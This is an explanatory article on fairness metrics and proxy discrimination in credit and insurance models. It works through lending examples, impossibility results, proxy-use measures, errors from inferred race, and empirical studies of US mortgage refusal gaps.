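P( default | estimate = v, group g ) = v

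The model meets this requirement in the income-only case. In the hidden-difference case, its estimate of 9.2% for high-income residents of S is too high for members of A, who default 5% of the time, and too low for members of B, who default 11% of the time. The model's average estimate of B's risk is 15.2%, but B's actual default rate is 17%. A blind model can therefore understate a group's risk even though it approves that group less often.

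Elzayn and colleagues found this pattern in US mortgages. They trained a model on 2014 loans without using race as an input, then tested it on 2017 loans. The model underestimated defaults more for Black borrowers than for White borrowers.

In the hidden-difference case, the residual group difference makes calibration fail, and using a proxy reduces the failure. The next table compares three models the lender could use in that case.

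| Features in the model | Approved (A, B) | Average estimate for B | Actual default rate in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 70%, 40% | 14.3% | 17% |
| Income and neighbourhood | 56%, 8% | 15.2% | 17% |
| Income and group | 70%, 0% | 17% | 17% |

Removing neighbourhood ends most of the proxy use but makes the estimates for B less accurate. An averaged-out score with equal weights would remove the rest but understate B's risk by 3 points. Of the three models, only the one that uses group membership directly is calibrated, and it approves nobody in B. A model that doesn't see group membership but has a perfect proxy for it would make the same estimates, so it would also be calibrated.

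Poor calibration shows that risk differs between groups in a way the model does not capture. Good calibration could mean that there is no such difference, or that the model has captured it through proxies.

### The same numbers from a different cause

A model that relies on a proxy can reproduce every figure in the income-only column. Suppose 40% of each group have high incomes, 30% middle incomes and 30% low incomes, so there is no income gap. In both groups, high-income people default 5% of the time and low-income people 15%. Middle-income people default 5% of the time in group A but 15% in group B. The lender also records the language that applicants speak at home, which matches group membership exactly.

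A blind model will use language to assign an estimate of 5% to middle-income members of A and 15% to those of B. The lender then approves 70% of A and 40% of B. All the metrics, including calibration, are the same as in the income-only case, but here the whole gap comes from a proxy.

Hardt and colleagues prove that this problem affects every test that uses only group, outcome and the model's score. They construct two scenarios that produce identical data on all three. In one, the best score depends on a stand-in for group, and in the other it depends only on something like income. In the language example, an auditor who also knew applicants' incomes could see the difference by comparing people with equal incomes.

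### Why the metrics conflict

In the income-only case the model is calibrated but fails equal opportunity. No adjustment could make it satisfy both calibration and equalized odds, because the groups default at different rates overall, 8% in A and 11% in B.

In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) prove that risk estimates can meet three fairness conditions together only if the groups have equal default rates or the model predicts every outcome perfectly. The first condition is calibration. The other two are balance conditions, which require that people who repay have the same average estimate in both groups, and that people who default do too.

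The reason takes a little algebra. Let x be the average estimate for people who repay and y the average for people who default. In a calibrated model, a group's average estimate equals its default rate d, so

d = (1 − d)x + dy, which gives d = x / (1 + x − y)

If x and y are the same in both groups, d must be the same too, unless the model is perfect. In a perfect model, x is 0 and y is 1, so the formula doesn't determine d. In the income-only case, people who would repay have a higher average predicted risk in B (x = 10.7%) than in A (x = 7.8%).

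Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derives a similar result for yes-or-no decisions. For a lender, it links the refusal rates of people who would repay and people who would default:

refusal rate of repayers = d/(1 − d) × (1 − v)/v × refusal rate of defaulters

Here v is the default rate among refused applicants, which is 15% in both groups in the income-only case. In A, where d is 8%, the lender must refuse repayers at 0.49 times the rate it refuses defaulters (28% and 56%). In B, where d is 11%, the ratio must be 0.70 (57% and 82%). As long as v is the same in both groups and the lender refuses some defaulters, the refusal rates for repayers and for defaulters can't both be equal across the two groups.

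Chouldechova studied COMPAS, software that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as their White counterparts to receive a high-risk rating. The software's maker replied that a high-risk rating meant the same chance of reoffending in both groups. Both claims were true of the data, in which 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended.

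These results don't depend on proxies. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that people with the same features have the same risk whatever their group, as in the income-only case. A lender may therefore fail one of these metrics only because the groups' default rates differ.

### Default rates under a single standard

Predictive parity can fail even when a lender treats everyone alike and estimates every risk correctly. The income-only case doesn't show this because all approved applicants have the same 5% risk. Suppose instead that there are three income levels, with default rates of 2%, 8% and 15%.

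| | Top income (2% default) | Middle income (8%) | Low income (15%) | Default rate among approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 200 | 300 | 3.7% |
| B | 100 | 300 | 600 | 6.5% |

With the cut-off at 8.5%, the lender approves everyone with a top or middle income, which is still 70% of A and 40% of B. It can expect 26 defaults in each group, from 700 borrowers in A and 400 in B, so the average default rate is 3.7% in A and 6.5% in B. The averages differ because a larger share of A's borrowers have a default risk far below the cut-off. Statisticians call this problem inframarginality.

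The 6.5% does not mean that the lender was too generous to B. The lender could also pass the test while applying a much stricter standard to B. If it approved all 200 middle-income applicants from A but only 40 of the 300 from B, approved applicants would default 3.7% of the time in both groups.

Comparing people right at the cut-off avoids the problem in principle. In the table, those are the middle-income applicants, who default 8% of the time in both groups. Elzayn and colleagues approximated this comparison with people who had one mortgage application approved and a near-identical one refused. Black and Hispanic people in this position defaulted more often than White people. Elzayn and colleagues suggest that lenders may have applied slightly looser standards to Black and Hispanic applicants or used models that understated their risk. The hidden-difference case fits the second explanation,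 since the lender applies one cut-off but approves borrowers from B who are riskier than it estimated. *A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) uses the lender's profits instead.

### Enforcing a metric

A lender can satisfy any of the approval metrics by treating the same risk estimate differently in each group. Hardt and colleagues show how to do this without retraining the model. The lender sets a separate cut-off on the existing score for each group, choosing the most profitable combination that satisfies the metric. Equalized odds may also require a lottery among some applicants. In the worked example, all the approval metrics require one because so many applicants have the same estimate.

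The next table gives the most profitable way to meet each requirement in the income-only case.

| Requirement | Approved in A | Approved in B | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 40% | $385,000 |
| Demographic parity | 40% | 40% | $280,000 |
| Equal opportunity | 41% | 40% | $285,000 |
| Equalized odds | 50% | 50% | $253,000 |

For the lender, the cheaper way to satisfy demographic parity or equal opportunity is to refuse nearly 300 high-income members of A rather than lend to low-income members of B, so B gains nothing. If a regulator also forbade the lender to refuse anyone it now accepts, the lender would have to lend to about 310 low-income members of B to satisfy equal opportunity. Of these, 46 or 47 would default. This would cost the lender about $201,000, slightly more than the $195,000 for demographic parity.

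Hardt and colleagues estimated these costs using 301,536 credit scores from 2003. A single cut-off for all racial groups earned 99.3% of the maximum possible profit. Equal opportunity earned 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. Demographic parity was the most expensive requirement there but not in the worked example, so which requirement costs most depends on how risk is distributed. Their lender broke even on people with an 18% chance of defaulting on at least one of their accounts, a much broader measure than default on a single new loan.

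They prefer equal opportunity partly because a perfect model would satisfy it. In the income-only case, a lender that could foresee every default would approve 92% of A and 89% of B, so most of the 30-point gap comes from uncertainty. The lender refuses 900 people, 765 of whom would have repaid. Equal opportunity makes the lender bear more of the cost of that uncertainty, which gives it a reason to look for better information.

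The main objection to these adjustments is that they all use the protected attribute directly. The income-only model treats people with the same income alike. After an adjustment, a low-income member of B may get a loan that a low-income member of A can't, or a high-income member of A may be refused a loan that a high-income member of B still gets. Hardt and colleagues acknowledge that their correction amounts to a form of affirmative action when risk depends only on income.

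Enforcing a metric also doesn't stop a model from using proxies. Suppose the lender in the hidden-difference case keeps its score but sets separate cut-offs so that it approves 40% of each group. It now accepts all 400 high-income members of B. In A, it accepts 400 of the 560 high-income members who live outside S and still refuses all 140 who live in S. This satisfies demographic parity, but neighbourhood still counts against those 140 people. Expected profit falls from $176,000 to $40,000, largely because B's high-income borrowers default 11% of the time.

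### Transforming inputs or scores

A lender can change the data instead of the cut-off, for example by replacing each applicant's risk estimate with their rank within their own group, or by adjusting incomes until both groups have the same distribution. If the lender adds 10 to every income in B, as in the earlier bell-curve example, it approves exactly the same people as it would with a minimum of 60 for A and 50 for B. Adjusting the data this way therefore has the same drawbacks as separate cut-offs and is open to the same objection.

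Other methods transform all the features together to remove as much information about group as possible while keeping other information. The effect depends on which features contain the information about group. In the income-only case, removing it from neighbourhood does not affect predictions, because the model gives neighbourhood no weight. Removing it from income discards real differences in risk, as does ranking applicants within their own group. A lender that wants only to stop proxy use has no reason to transform income this way.

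### Lower cut-offs for lower-income areas

A lender can also vary the cut-off by neighbourhood, which avoids using race or sex directly. *One Threshold Doesn't Fit All* (Meursault, Moulton and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea on US credit records from 2000 to 2021. It classed an area as lower-income if its median income was below 80% of the median for the surrounding metropolitan area, or for the state outside metropolitan areas. A lender might, for example, lower its minimum credit score from 700 to 650 in those areas, an example given in the Philadelphia Fed's *In Consumer Credit Markets, Can Fairness and Profits Rise Simultaneously*.

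With a single cut-off, an XGBoost model approved 85% of people in lower-income areas who would repay, compared with 91% in other areas. Using a lower cut-off for the lower-income areas closed this gap without changing any decisions elsewhere.

| Share of people in lower-income areas | Single cut-off | Separate cut-offs |
|---|---|---|
| Approved and would repay | 58.6% | 68.2% |
| Approved and would default | 2.3% | 4.1% |

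About one in six of the additional borrowers would default. The Philadelphia Fed's *Advancing Fairness in Lending Through Machine Learning* notes that default harms borrowers as well as the lender, since it can lead to court action and make it harder to borrow again.

Meursault and colleagues estimate that lenders would lose about 0.6% of simulated profit, assuming each default loses four times what a repaid loan earns. The shares in the table don't quite fit this estimate, because an extra 9.6 points of repaid loans would outweigh four times the extra 1.8 points of defaults, and profit should have risen slightly. The cost looks small either way, but the exact figure deserves little weight. Meursault and colleagues also had to assume that people would repay a new loan as reliably as they repaid their existing debts.

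In the simulation, XGBoost with separate cut-offs earned more than an older logistic regression with a single cut-off. In the published version of the paper, Meursault, Moulton and colleagues (2025) also conclude that the gains from machine learning outweigh the cost of equal access. But according to the 2022 estimates, a lender would earn slightly more still by using XGBoost with a single cut-off, so a profit-seeking lender would have no reason to adopt separate cut-offs.

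Using neighbourhood instead of group also makes the policy less precise. In the income-only case, the lender could equalise approval rates between A and B by approving some low-income residents of S, chosen by lottery. This would take 386 loans and cost about $251,000, compared with 300 loans and $195,000 if the lender could select members of B directly. Some of the loans would go to members of A who live in S, while low-income members of B who live elsewhere would get none.

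The lender would also give weight to neighbourhood when it has no effect on repayment, this time to help the group that mostly lives there. Meursault and colleagues leave open whether US fair-lending law allows this.

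## Measures that isolate the use of proxies

The common metrics don't include applicants' features, so an auditor can't use them to distinguish an income gap from proxy use. An auditor who also knows those features can better distinguish the two, starting by comparing people with the same income.

### Comparing people with equal incomes

Conditional parity requires equal approval rates among applicants who match on a chosen set of features, called controls. With income as the only control, it distinguishes the two versions of the worked example.

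| | Income-only case (A, B) | Hidden-difference case (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| High income approved | 100%, 100% | 80%, 20% |
| Low income approved | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |

In the income-only case, the 30-point approval gap disappears. In the hidden-difference case, a 60-point gap remains among high-income applicants because the lender refuses everyone in neighbourhood S, where 80% of group B and 20% of group A live.

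Auditors often want one figure for all income levels, but that figure depends on how the levels are weighted. Averaging the gaps of 60 and 0 points gives 42 points with A's mix of incomes and 24 with B's. A linear regression of approval on income and group gives about 34.

In insurance, the equivalent test compares prices. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* applies it to the premiums that 34 car insurers quoted in Illinois. Every insurer quoted higher premiums in mostly minority zip codes than in White zip codes with comparable risk, with gaps of $34 to $158 a year.

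### Too few controls and too many

The result of a conditional parity test depends heavily on which features the auditor accepts as controls. The next table shows the approval gap in percentage points.

| Controls | Income-only case | Hidden-difference case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 48 |
| Neighbourhood | 30 in S, 30 elsewhere | 0 in S, 30 elsewhere |
| Income | 0 | 60 at high incomes, 0 at low |
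| Income and neighbourhood | 0 | 0 |

Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018) describe both kinds of error in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*. In the income-only case, an auditor who leaves out income finds a gap that has nothing to do with proxies, which is omitted-variable bias. In the hidden-difference case, controlling for neighbourhood as well as income leads to included-variable bias. The auditor finds no gap because a blind model has to treat people with identical features alike.

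The proposed remedy, risk-adjusted regression, replaces the list of controls with a single control for estimated risk. The auditor estimates each applicant's risk, compares decisions among people with the same estimate, and checks how far an unrecorded factor could change the result.

This comparison works well for detecting old-fashioned redlining. Suppose the lender in the income-only case refuses everyone in S out of prejudice. All high-income applicants have a 5% risk, but the lender approves 80% of those in A and 20% of those in B, so the comparison shows a 60-point gap.

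Comparing decisions for people with the same estimated risk works badly when the proxy helps to predict default. If the auditor in the hidden-difference case estimates risk from income and neighbourhood, as the lender does, people with the same estimated risk always get the same decision and the gap is zero. If the auditor adds group membership, the four risks are 5% and 15% in A and 11% and 21% in B. No member of A then has the same risk as any member of B, so the auditor can't compare the groups at equal risk.

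Controlling for income alone avoids these problems but can't detect the use of income itself as a proxy. If the lender in the hidden-difference case uses only income, it passes the test, even though income's link with group accounts for 1.8 of the 11.8 points between its two estimates.

### Averaging out group membership

A blind model's estimate is an average of the two groups' risks, weighted by how likely someone with the applicant's features is to belong to each. The averaged-out score of Lindholm and colleagues replaces those changing weights with fixed ones:

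s(x) = w_A × r_A(x) + w_B × r_B(x), where w_A + w_B = 1

The lender fits a model that includes group membership. It then calculates each applicant's risk twice, once as a member of group A and once as a member of group B, and averages the two results. It needs to know people's groups to fit the model but not to score a new applicant.

With equal weights in the hidden-difference case, every high-income applicant scores (5% + 11%)/2 = 8% and every low-income applicant scores (15% + 21%)/2 = 18%, wherever they live. With the cut-off at 8.5%, the lender approves 70% of A and 40% of B, so the approval gap falls to 30 points. By this measure, 30 of the original 48 points come from income and 18 from proxy use.

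The economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor proposed a related method in 2011 for models that profile job seekers. In a linear regression, the modeler includes group when fitting the weights, then gives everyone the average value for group when making predictions. In the hidden-difference case, setting group to one half for everyone adds 3 percentage points to group A's risks of 5% and 15%, which gives the same scores of 8% and 18%.

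Lindholm and colleagues show that the lender can also get this result by reweighting the training data. It weights each record by the overall share of that person's group divided by the group's share among people with the same features, then fits a model that omits group. High-income residents of S include 140 members of A and 320 of B. Weights of 1.64 and 0.72 make each group count as 230 people, so living in S no longer indicates group.

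### How the weights affect the split

The division into 30 and 18 points depends on w, the weight on B. A high-income applicant scores 5% plus 6w percentage points, which exceeds 8.5% when w is above about 0.58. The lender then approves nobody, so the gap falls to zero and the same subtraction would attribute all 48 points to proxy use.

Lindholm and colleagues allow any fixed weights, and a common choice is each group's share of the population. If B made up two-thirds of the population, this choice would make w 0.67, and no applicant would get a loan at this cut-off.

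Comparing scores instead of approvals gives a result that doesn't depend on the weights in this example. The blind model's average estimate is 9.8% for A and 15.2% for B, a difference of 5.4 points. The averaged-out scores differ by 3.0 points, so the remaining 2.4 points are attributed to proxy use. The weights don't change this result because B's risk is 6 points higher than A's at both income levels. If that difference varied with income, the weights would affect the split of the scores too.

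Averaging also requires an estimate of each group's risk at every combination of features. In the earlier example where home language matches group exactly, no member of B speaks A's language at home. The data provide no basis for estimating the risk of a member of B who does, so any estimate depends on the model's formula.

Removing the use of proxies makes predictions somewhat less accurate. In the second insurance example of Lindholm and colleagues, where pregnancy raises women's claims, the mean squared error is 197 for the blind price and 218 for the averaged-out price. The averaged-out price is also about 4% too low on average, so an insurer would have to raise all its prices to cover claims.

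### Which applicants proxying affects

The difference between an applicant's blind estimate and their averaged-out one shows how much proxying changes their estimate. Côté, Côté and Charpentier (2025), in *A scalable toolbox for exposing indirect discrimination in insurance rates*, call this difference proxy vulnerability.

| | Blind estimate | Averaged-out score | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
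| High income, lives in S | 9.2% | 8% | +1.2 |
| High income, lives elsewhere | 5.75% | 8% | −2.25 |
| Low income, lives in S | 20.3% | 18% | +2.3 |
| Low income, lives elsewhere | 17.0% | 18% | −1.0 |

The differences cancel out across all 2,000 applicants, but living in S always raises the estimate. The largest increase is for low-income residents of S, whom the lender would refuse anyway. The smaller increase for high-income residents leads the lender to refuse 460 people it would otherwise approve, 140 of them members of A.

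Côté and colleagues calculated these differences for about 768,000 insured vehicles in Québec, treating a low credit score as the protected attribute. They found that if an insurer merely left out the credit score, most customers would pay slightly less than under a price that controlled for it, but a minority could pay 15% to 30% too much. An average over the whole portfolio would hide these overcharges. The size of the effect may be quite different for race or for loans.

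### A single number for proxy use

Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity-based measures of discrimination in insurance pricing*, turn the same idea into one number for a whole portfolio. In the notation of the lending example, it is

PD = min E[ ( p(X) − c − v_A r_A(X) − v_B r_B(X) )² ] / Var( p(X) )

Here p(X) is the model's estimate for a random applicant, E is the average and Var is the variance. The minimum is over a constant c and weights v_A and v_B, which can't be negative or add up to more than 1. The formula measures the distance between the model's estimates and the closest proxy-free score, as a share of the variance in those estimates.

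The constant is there because a lender isn't using a proxy if it gives everyone the same estimate or mixes a flat estimate with an averaged-out score. PD is zero exactly when the estimates have this form. The numerator is an average of squares, so it is zero only if the match is perfect for practically every applicant.

The next table compares three models for the hidden-difference case.

| Model | Approved (A, B) | Approval gap at high incomes | PD |
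|---|---|---|---|
| Income and neighbourhood | 56%, 8% | 60 points | 0.096 |
| Income | 70%, 40% | 0 | 0.024 |
| Averaged-out score | 70%, 40% | 0 | 0 |

PD shows the proxying through income that conditional parity misses. It also doesn't depend on the cut-off, and an auditor can calculate it without knowing how the lender's model works. In the income-only case, all three models have a PD of zero.

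Without the limit on the weights, the formula could reproduce the income model's estimates by increasing the true difference between income levels from 10 points to 11.8, and PD would be zero.

An auditor can also use Shapley values to divide PD among the features. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over every order in which the features can be added. In the first model, neighbourhood accounts for 84% of PD and income for 16%.

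### When the measure misses proxy use

The definition that allows flatter estimates can also hide proxying. Lindholm and colleagues give an example in which the protected group is at higher risk, but the feature that indicates membership is associated with lower risk. The two effects partly cancel, and PD is zero.

In a lending version, default rates are the same as in the hidden-difference case, but 70% of B and 40% of A have high incomes, and the lender uses only income. A high income therefore makes an applicant more likely to belong to B. The blind estimates are 8.8% for high-income applicants and 17% for low-income ones, compared with averaged-out scores of 8% and 18%. With a cut-off of 8.5%, a lender using the blind estimates refuses all 1,100 high-income applicants, but would approve them using the averaged-out scores. Yet PD is zero, because the blind estimates differ by less than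 the true 10 points and so can be written as a mixture of the averaged-out scores and a flat estimate.

For models that simply predict the outcome, Lindholm and colleagues mention a stricter version in which c must be zero and the weights must add up to 1. It gives about 0.05 here and is the safer choice for a lender's blind default model.

### An application to car insurance

Lindholm and colleagues tested their measure on a large multinational insurer's motor policies from around the turn of the century. The portfolio covers 165,511 policy-years and 41,608 claims. The insurer recorded customers' ethnicity under five codes but did not use it to set prices. Customers with code 1 made about 36 claims per 100 policy-years, compared with 23 to 26 for the other four codes.

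| Price | Share of price variance between ethnic groups | PD |
|---|---|---|
| Uses ethnicity | 8.9% | 0.00924 |
| Blind | 6.4% | 0.00277 |
| Averaged-out | 5.3% | 0 |

Removing the use of proxies left most of the price differences between groups in place, because the groups also differed in age, vehicles and other features that predict claims.

PD is a ratio of squares, so its square root gives the typical distortion relative to the typical spread in prices. For a PD of 0.00277, that is about 5%. Lindholm and colleagues judged the effect material after comparing it with deliberate distortions of the model. The effect was strongest for drivers aged around 20 with ethnicity code 1.

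### Proxy use and demographic parity

A lending model can have equal approval rates or average prices across groups whether or not it uses proxies. Lindholm and colleagues proved in 2024, using a counterexample for each direction, that avoiding proxy discrimination neither implies demographic parity nor follows from it.

Average prices can differ between groups even when the pricing uses no proxy. In one insurance example, the price equals the customer's age. The men are 10 years older on average than the women, so their average price is 10 higher.

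The second half requires a price that is independent of group but still relies on a proxy. Let two features, X₁ and X₂, and a protected attribute, D, be jointly normal with means of 0, variances of 2 and covariances of 1. Expected claims are 2X₁ − 3D, so X₂ has no effect on them once X₁ and D are known.

An insurer that can't see D predicts it from the two features as (X₁ + X₂)/3. The blind price is therefore

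2X₁ − 3 × (X₁ + X₂)/3 = X₁ − X₂

X₂ enters the blind price only because it helps to predict D. The covariance between this price and D is 1 − 1 = 0, so the two are independent, because the variables are jointly normal. The blind price therefore satisfies demographic parity, but only because it uses a proxy. The averaged-out price, 2X₁, removes the proxy but is correlated with D, so ending proxy use creates a disparity in this example.

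### Testing what a feature reveals

Some tests look only at proxy capacity, which an auditor can measure without any data on repayment. Sharma's test finds the value or range of a feature where the group's share is highest, and flags the feature if that share reaches

T = kπ / (1 − π + kπ)

where π is the group's share of all applicants and k is how many times as likely as non-members its members must be to fall in that range. With equal groups and k set at 3, the threshold is 75%, which is below B's 80% share of neighbourhood S.

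The formula adjusts for the size of the group. With a fixed threshold of 95%, members would have to be 19 times as likely as non-members to fall in the range if the group made up half of applicants, but 614 times as likely if it made up 3%.

Looking for the range of a feature that reveals the most about group membership also finds features that don't stand out on average. In one of Sharma's simulations, a group made up 20% of all records but 78% of the records in one range of a feature, even though the correlation between the feature and the group was only 0.02.

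But the test examines one feature at a time, which Sharma acknowledges as a limitation. Suppose 70% of B and 30% of A have some feature, and the same is true of a second, unrelated feature. An applicant with the first feature is 70% likely to belong to B, as is an applicant with the second, and this is below the 75% threshold. An applicant with both is 84% likely to belong to B.

A bigger problem is that a feature's capacity to act as a proxy does not show that the model uses it as one. The test flags S even in the income-only case, where the model gives S no weight. Sharma notes that lenders accept credit scores even though these also differ between groups, and suggests using such accepted features as a guide when setting the threshold k. The threshold then depends partly on industry custom.

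Sharma also proposes adjusting flagged features to make them less revealing, a method for which Upstart has patent applications pending. In Californian census data, adjusted versions of education kept 51% to 89% of the accuracy that education added to a model predicting who earns over $50,000. Adjusting features could reduce proxy use, but a test that measures only a feature's capacity to act as a proxy can't confirm that the model was using it as one.

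### Changing the group and changing the probability

Another common test is to change an applicant's recorded group and see whether the decision changes. A blind model's decision never changes, because group is not an input. Lindholm and colleagues (2026) point out that a standard measure of a price's direct sensitivity to the protected attribute is zero for every blind price. The result would be the same for the income-only model, the model that uses neighbourhood and a model that uses a perfect stand-in for group, such as home language.

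A more informative experiment changes the applicant's estimated probability of belonging to each group. Abootalebi, Tsanakas and Zhu (2026), in *Differential Measurement of Proxy Discrimination*, do this by calculating the risk from one set of features and the group probabilities from another. For two groups, the part of a feature's effect that comes from proxying is the change in the probability of belonging to group B multiplied by the residual group difference.

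In the hidden-difference case, moving a high-income applicant into S raises that probability from 12.5% to 69.6%. Multiplying the change by 6 points gives 3.4 points, the whole effect of the move. The same calculation for income gives the same 1.2 points of proxying as the regression weights.

Abootalebi and colleagues found weak but systematic proxying for gender in two insurance datasets. In one of them, age was by far the best predictor of gender, but being 40 years older lowered the odds that a policyholder was a woman by only about a third. Lenders' data may contain much stronger proxies.

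### Errors from inferred race

Nearly all of these measures require knowing each applicant's group, which US lenders are generally not allowed to record except for mortgages. The usual substitute is to infer race from names and addresses, but errors in the inference can make a gap look larger or smaller than it is.

Suppose an auditor in the worked example labels everyone in S as B and everyone else as A, and these labels are right 80% of the time. In the income-only case, the lender approves 46% of people in S and 64% elsewhere, so the measured gap is 18 points, while the true gap between A and B is 30. In the hidden-difference case, the lender approves nobody in S and 64% elsewhere, so the measured gap is 64 points, while the true gap is 48.

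*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) explains both results. Each inferred group is a mixture of the true groups, which brings the inferred groups' average outcomes closer together. But errors that depend on neighbourhood can also be related to the decision, which may push the averages apart. Xin and colleagues found both mechanisms when they linked self-reported race from North Carolina voter records to car insurance premiums.

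Errors in inferring race appear to hide much of the approval gap in small-business lending. Greenwald, Howell and colleagues (2023), in *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?*, studied about 12,000 firms that applied for loans through the online marketplace Lendio between 2017 and 2019. They classified owners as Black or non-Black from LinkedIn photographs, using software and then human checks, and compared the results with race inferred from surnames and addresses. The approval rate for Black applicants was 1.3 percentage points lower using inferred race and 2.3 points lower using the photographs, so inference, the usual method, understated the gap by 43%.

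Photographs are also an imperfect benchmark for race, but a better one than names and addresses. Among borrowers from a pandemic loan programme who had stated their race, the photograph-based label had a correlation of 0.87 with self-identified race, compared with 0.52 for the label inferred from name and address. The name-and-address label made more than twice as many errors as correct identifications of Black borrowers.

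The errors also varied with social class. The method tended to miss more educated Black borrowers and to misclassify non-Black borrowers in poorer areas as Black. Greenwald and colleagues suggest that lenders judged on inferred race have an incentive to approve people whom the method labels as Black, whether or not they are. Their data are consistent with lenders doing this but don't prove it.

Inferred race is especially unsuited to testing whether neighbourhood is a proxy, because the auditor has already used neighbourhood to guess race. Sharma's correction for uncertain labels fails in this case. Where it does work, it can make a large difference. If a method gives members of a group an average probability of 0.9 and non-members 0.1, and 95% of the people in some range of a feature belong to the group, their share appears to be 86%.

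### Statistical errors in the tests

Even with accurate group labels, an auditor can draw the wrong conclusion by misjudging the uncertainty in a result. The test that adds group to a regression and checks whether another feature's weight moves is a good example. If b₁ and b₂ are the weights before and after, the variance of the difference is

Var(b₁ − b₂) = Var(b₁) + Var(b₂) − 2 Cov(b₁, b₂)

*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* points out that standard practice treats the two regressions as independent and so omits the covariance term. But both regressions use the same people and the same prices, so their errors are closely related. If each estimated weight has a standard error of 1 and the correlation between the two estimates is 0.99, the true standard error of the difference is 0.14, while the usual formula gives 1.41.

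This error reversed the results for the 34 Illinois insurers. The usual formula flagged none of them for proxy discrimination, but with the corrected formula, all 34 had a statistically significant shift, and 16 also exceeded the threshold for a shift large enough to matter. The corrected standard errors were 92% smaller on average, according to UNSW BusinessThink's *A four-step framework*.

The data are zip-code averages with inferred demographics, and Fei Huang, one of the researchers, warns against drawing conclusions about any single insurer. All 34 shifts were statistically significant, but that means little on its own, because any shift above zero will pass the test if the estimates are precise enough. Who is flagged therefore depends on the threshold chosen.

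A non-significant result does not prove that a lender uses no proxies. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* recommends equivalence testing, in which a firm passes only if the data show that the gap lies within a stated tolerance. Suppose the tolerance is 5 percentage points and a lender approves 90% of high-income applicants in each group. With 100 such applicants per group, the 90% confidence interval for the gap in approval rates runs from about −7 to +7 points, so the result is inconclusive. With 1,000 per group, the interval narrows to about −2 to +2 points, and the lender passes.

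## What studies of real lending have found

### Mortgage refusals among applicants with similar finances

US mortgage lenders refused 18% of Black applicants and 8% of White applicants in 2018 and 2019. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) examines how much of that difference remains among people with the same finances. It uses the confidential version of the records lenders file under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. Since 2018, these records have included credit scores, loan-to-value ratios and debt-to-income ratios. The main sample covers nearly 9 million applications for 30-year fixed-rate loans.

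Lenders ran all these applications through automated underwriting software from Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac or the Federal Housing Administration, and the records also include the software's recommendations. The software may not use race or stand-ins for it, such as location. It still recommended against Black applicants 8.5 percentage points more often than White ones, close to the 9.1-point gap in the lenders' own decisions. Among applicants with the same recorded finances, the software's gap shrank to 1.5 points. Because the software doesn't use race, Bhutta and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to features missing from the records, such as cash reserves.

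The gap between Black and White applicants in lenders' own refusal rates fell from 9.1 percentage points to 2.0 once Bhutta and colleagues controlled for recorded finances, the software's recommendation, the lender and the county. By this estimate, lenders refused about 18% of Black applicants and would have refused about 16% of White applicants with the same profiles. For the 676,000 Black applicants in the sample, the difference is roughly 13,500 refusals over two years. Gaps of about 1 point remained for Hispanic and Asian applicants. In the published version, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025) also estimate unexplained gaps of 1 to 2 points.

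A second analysis covers about 9.7 million applications, including some that did not go through the three systems, and adds the controls in stages. The table shows how many percentage points higher each group's refusal rate was than that of White applicants. Each row keeps the controls from the rows above it.

| Controls added | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.6 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
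| Income, loan amount and type, co-applicant, county and month | 8.4 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Credit score | 5.0 | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| Loan-to-value and debt-to-income ratios | 3.2 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Lender | 2.7 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| Census tract | 2.3 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

Income accounts for only part of the Black–White gap. Adding income and the other controls in its row reduces the 11.6-point gap by 3.2 points, and adding the credit score reduces it by another 3.4. These amounts depend on the order in which the controls are added, and income is also part of the debt-to-income ratio. Even so, a model of US mortgage lending in which only income differs between groups would miss much of the gap.

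The gap in refusal rates between Asian and White applicants widens after controlling for income and the other basic factors. Asian applicants in the main sample had higher average incomes than White applicants ($103,000 against $93,000), which probably hid part of the difference in how often lenders refused similar people.

The last row is a test for redlining. If lenders used location as a stand-in for race, comparing applicants within the same census tract should remove the part of the gap that this caused. It removes only 0.4 points for Black applicants, so location doesn't seem to explain much of the racial gap in refusals across the industry. An average over thousands of lenders could still hide a few that do use location this way.

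### Why earlier estimates were larger

The mortgage records had no credit scores before 2018, and studies without them found much wider gaps. Bhutta and colleagues cite two such studies. Bartlett, Morse and co-authors estimated gaps of 7 to 10 points in 2022 without controlling for credit scores. Giacoletti, Heimer and Yu found a Black–White gap of 7 points in 2023 without controlling for credit scores, loan-to-value ratios or debt-to-income ratios. When Bhutta and colleagues use only the fields available before 2018, they find a gap of 8.4 points in their own data, so the missing controls can account for most of the disagreement.

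Giacoletti and co-authors attribute at least half of their 7-point racial gap to unequal treatment, based on how the gap changes during a month. That would be at least 3.5 points, which is more than the entire unexplained gap in the newer data.

Munnell, Tootell and co-authors studied lending in Boston in the early 1990s. They had detailed financial information, and still found that lenders refused Black and Hispanic applicants about 8 percentage points more often than similar White applicants. Bhutta and colleagues, whose national study found a gap of 1 or 2 points, interpret the decline as progress in fair lending. That is the most natural explanation, although the earlier study covered only one city.

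### The last two points

The remaining gap could come from biased decisions or from finances that the records leave out. Bhutta and colleagues measured how strict each of the 100 largest lenders was with White applicants, given their recorded finances, and compared this with the lender's unexplained gap for Black applicants. The correlation was 0.63, and the gap averaged 0.7 points among the least strict third of lenders and 3.8 points among the strictest third.

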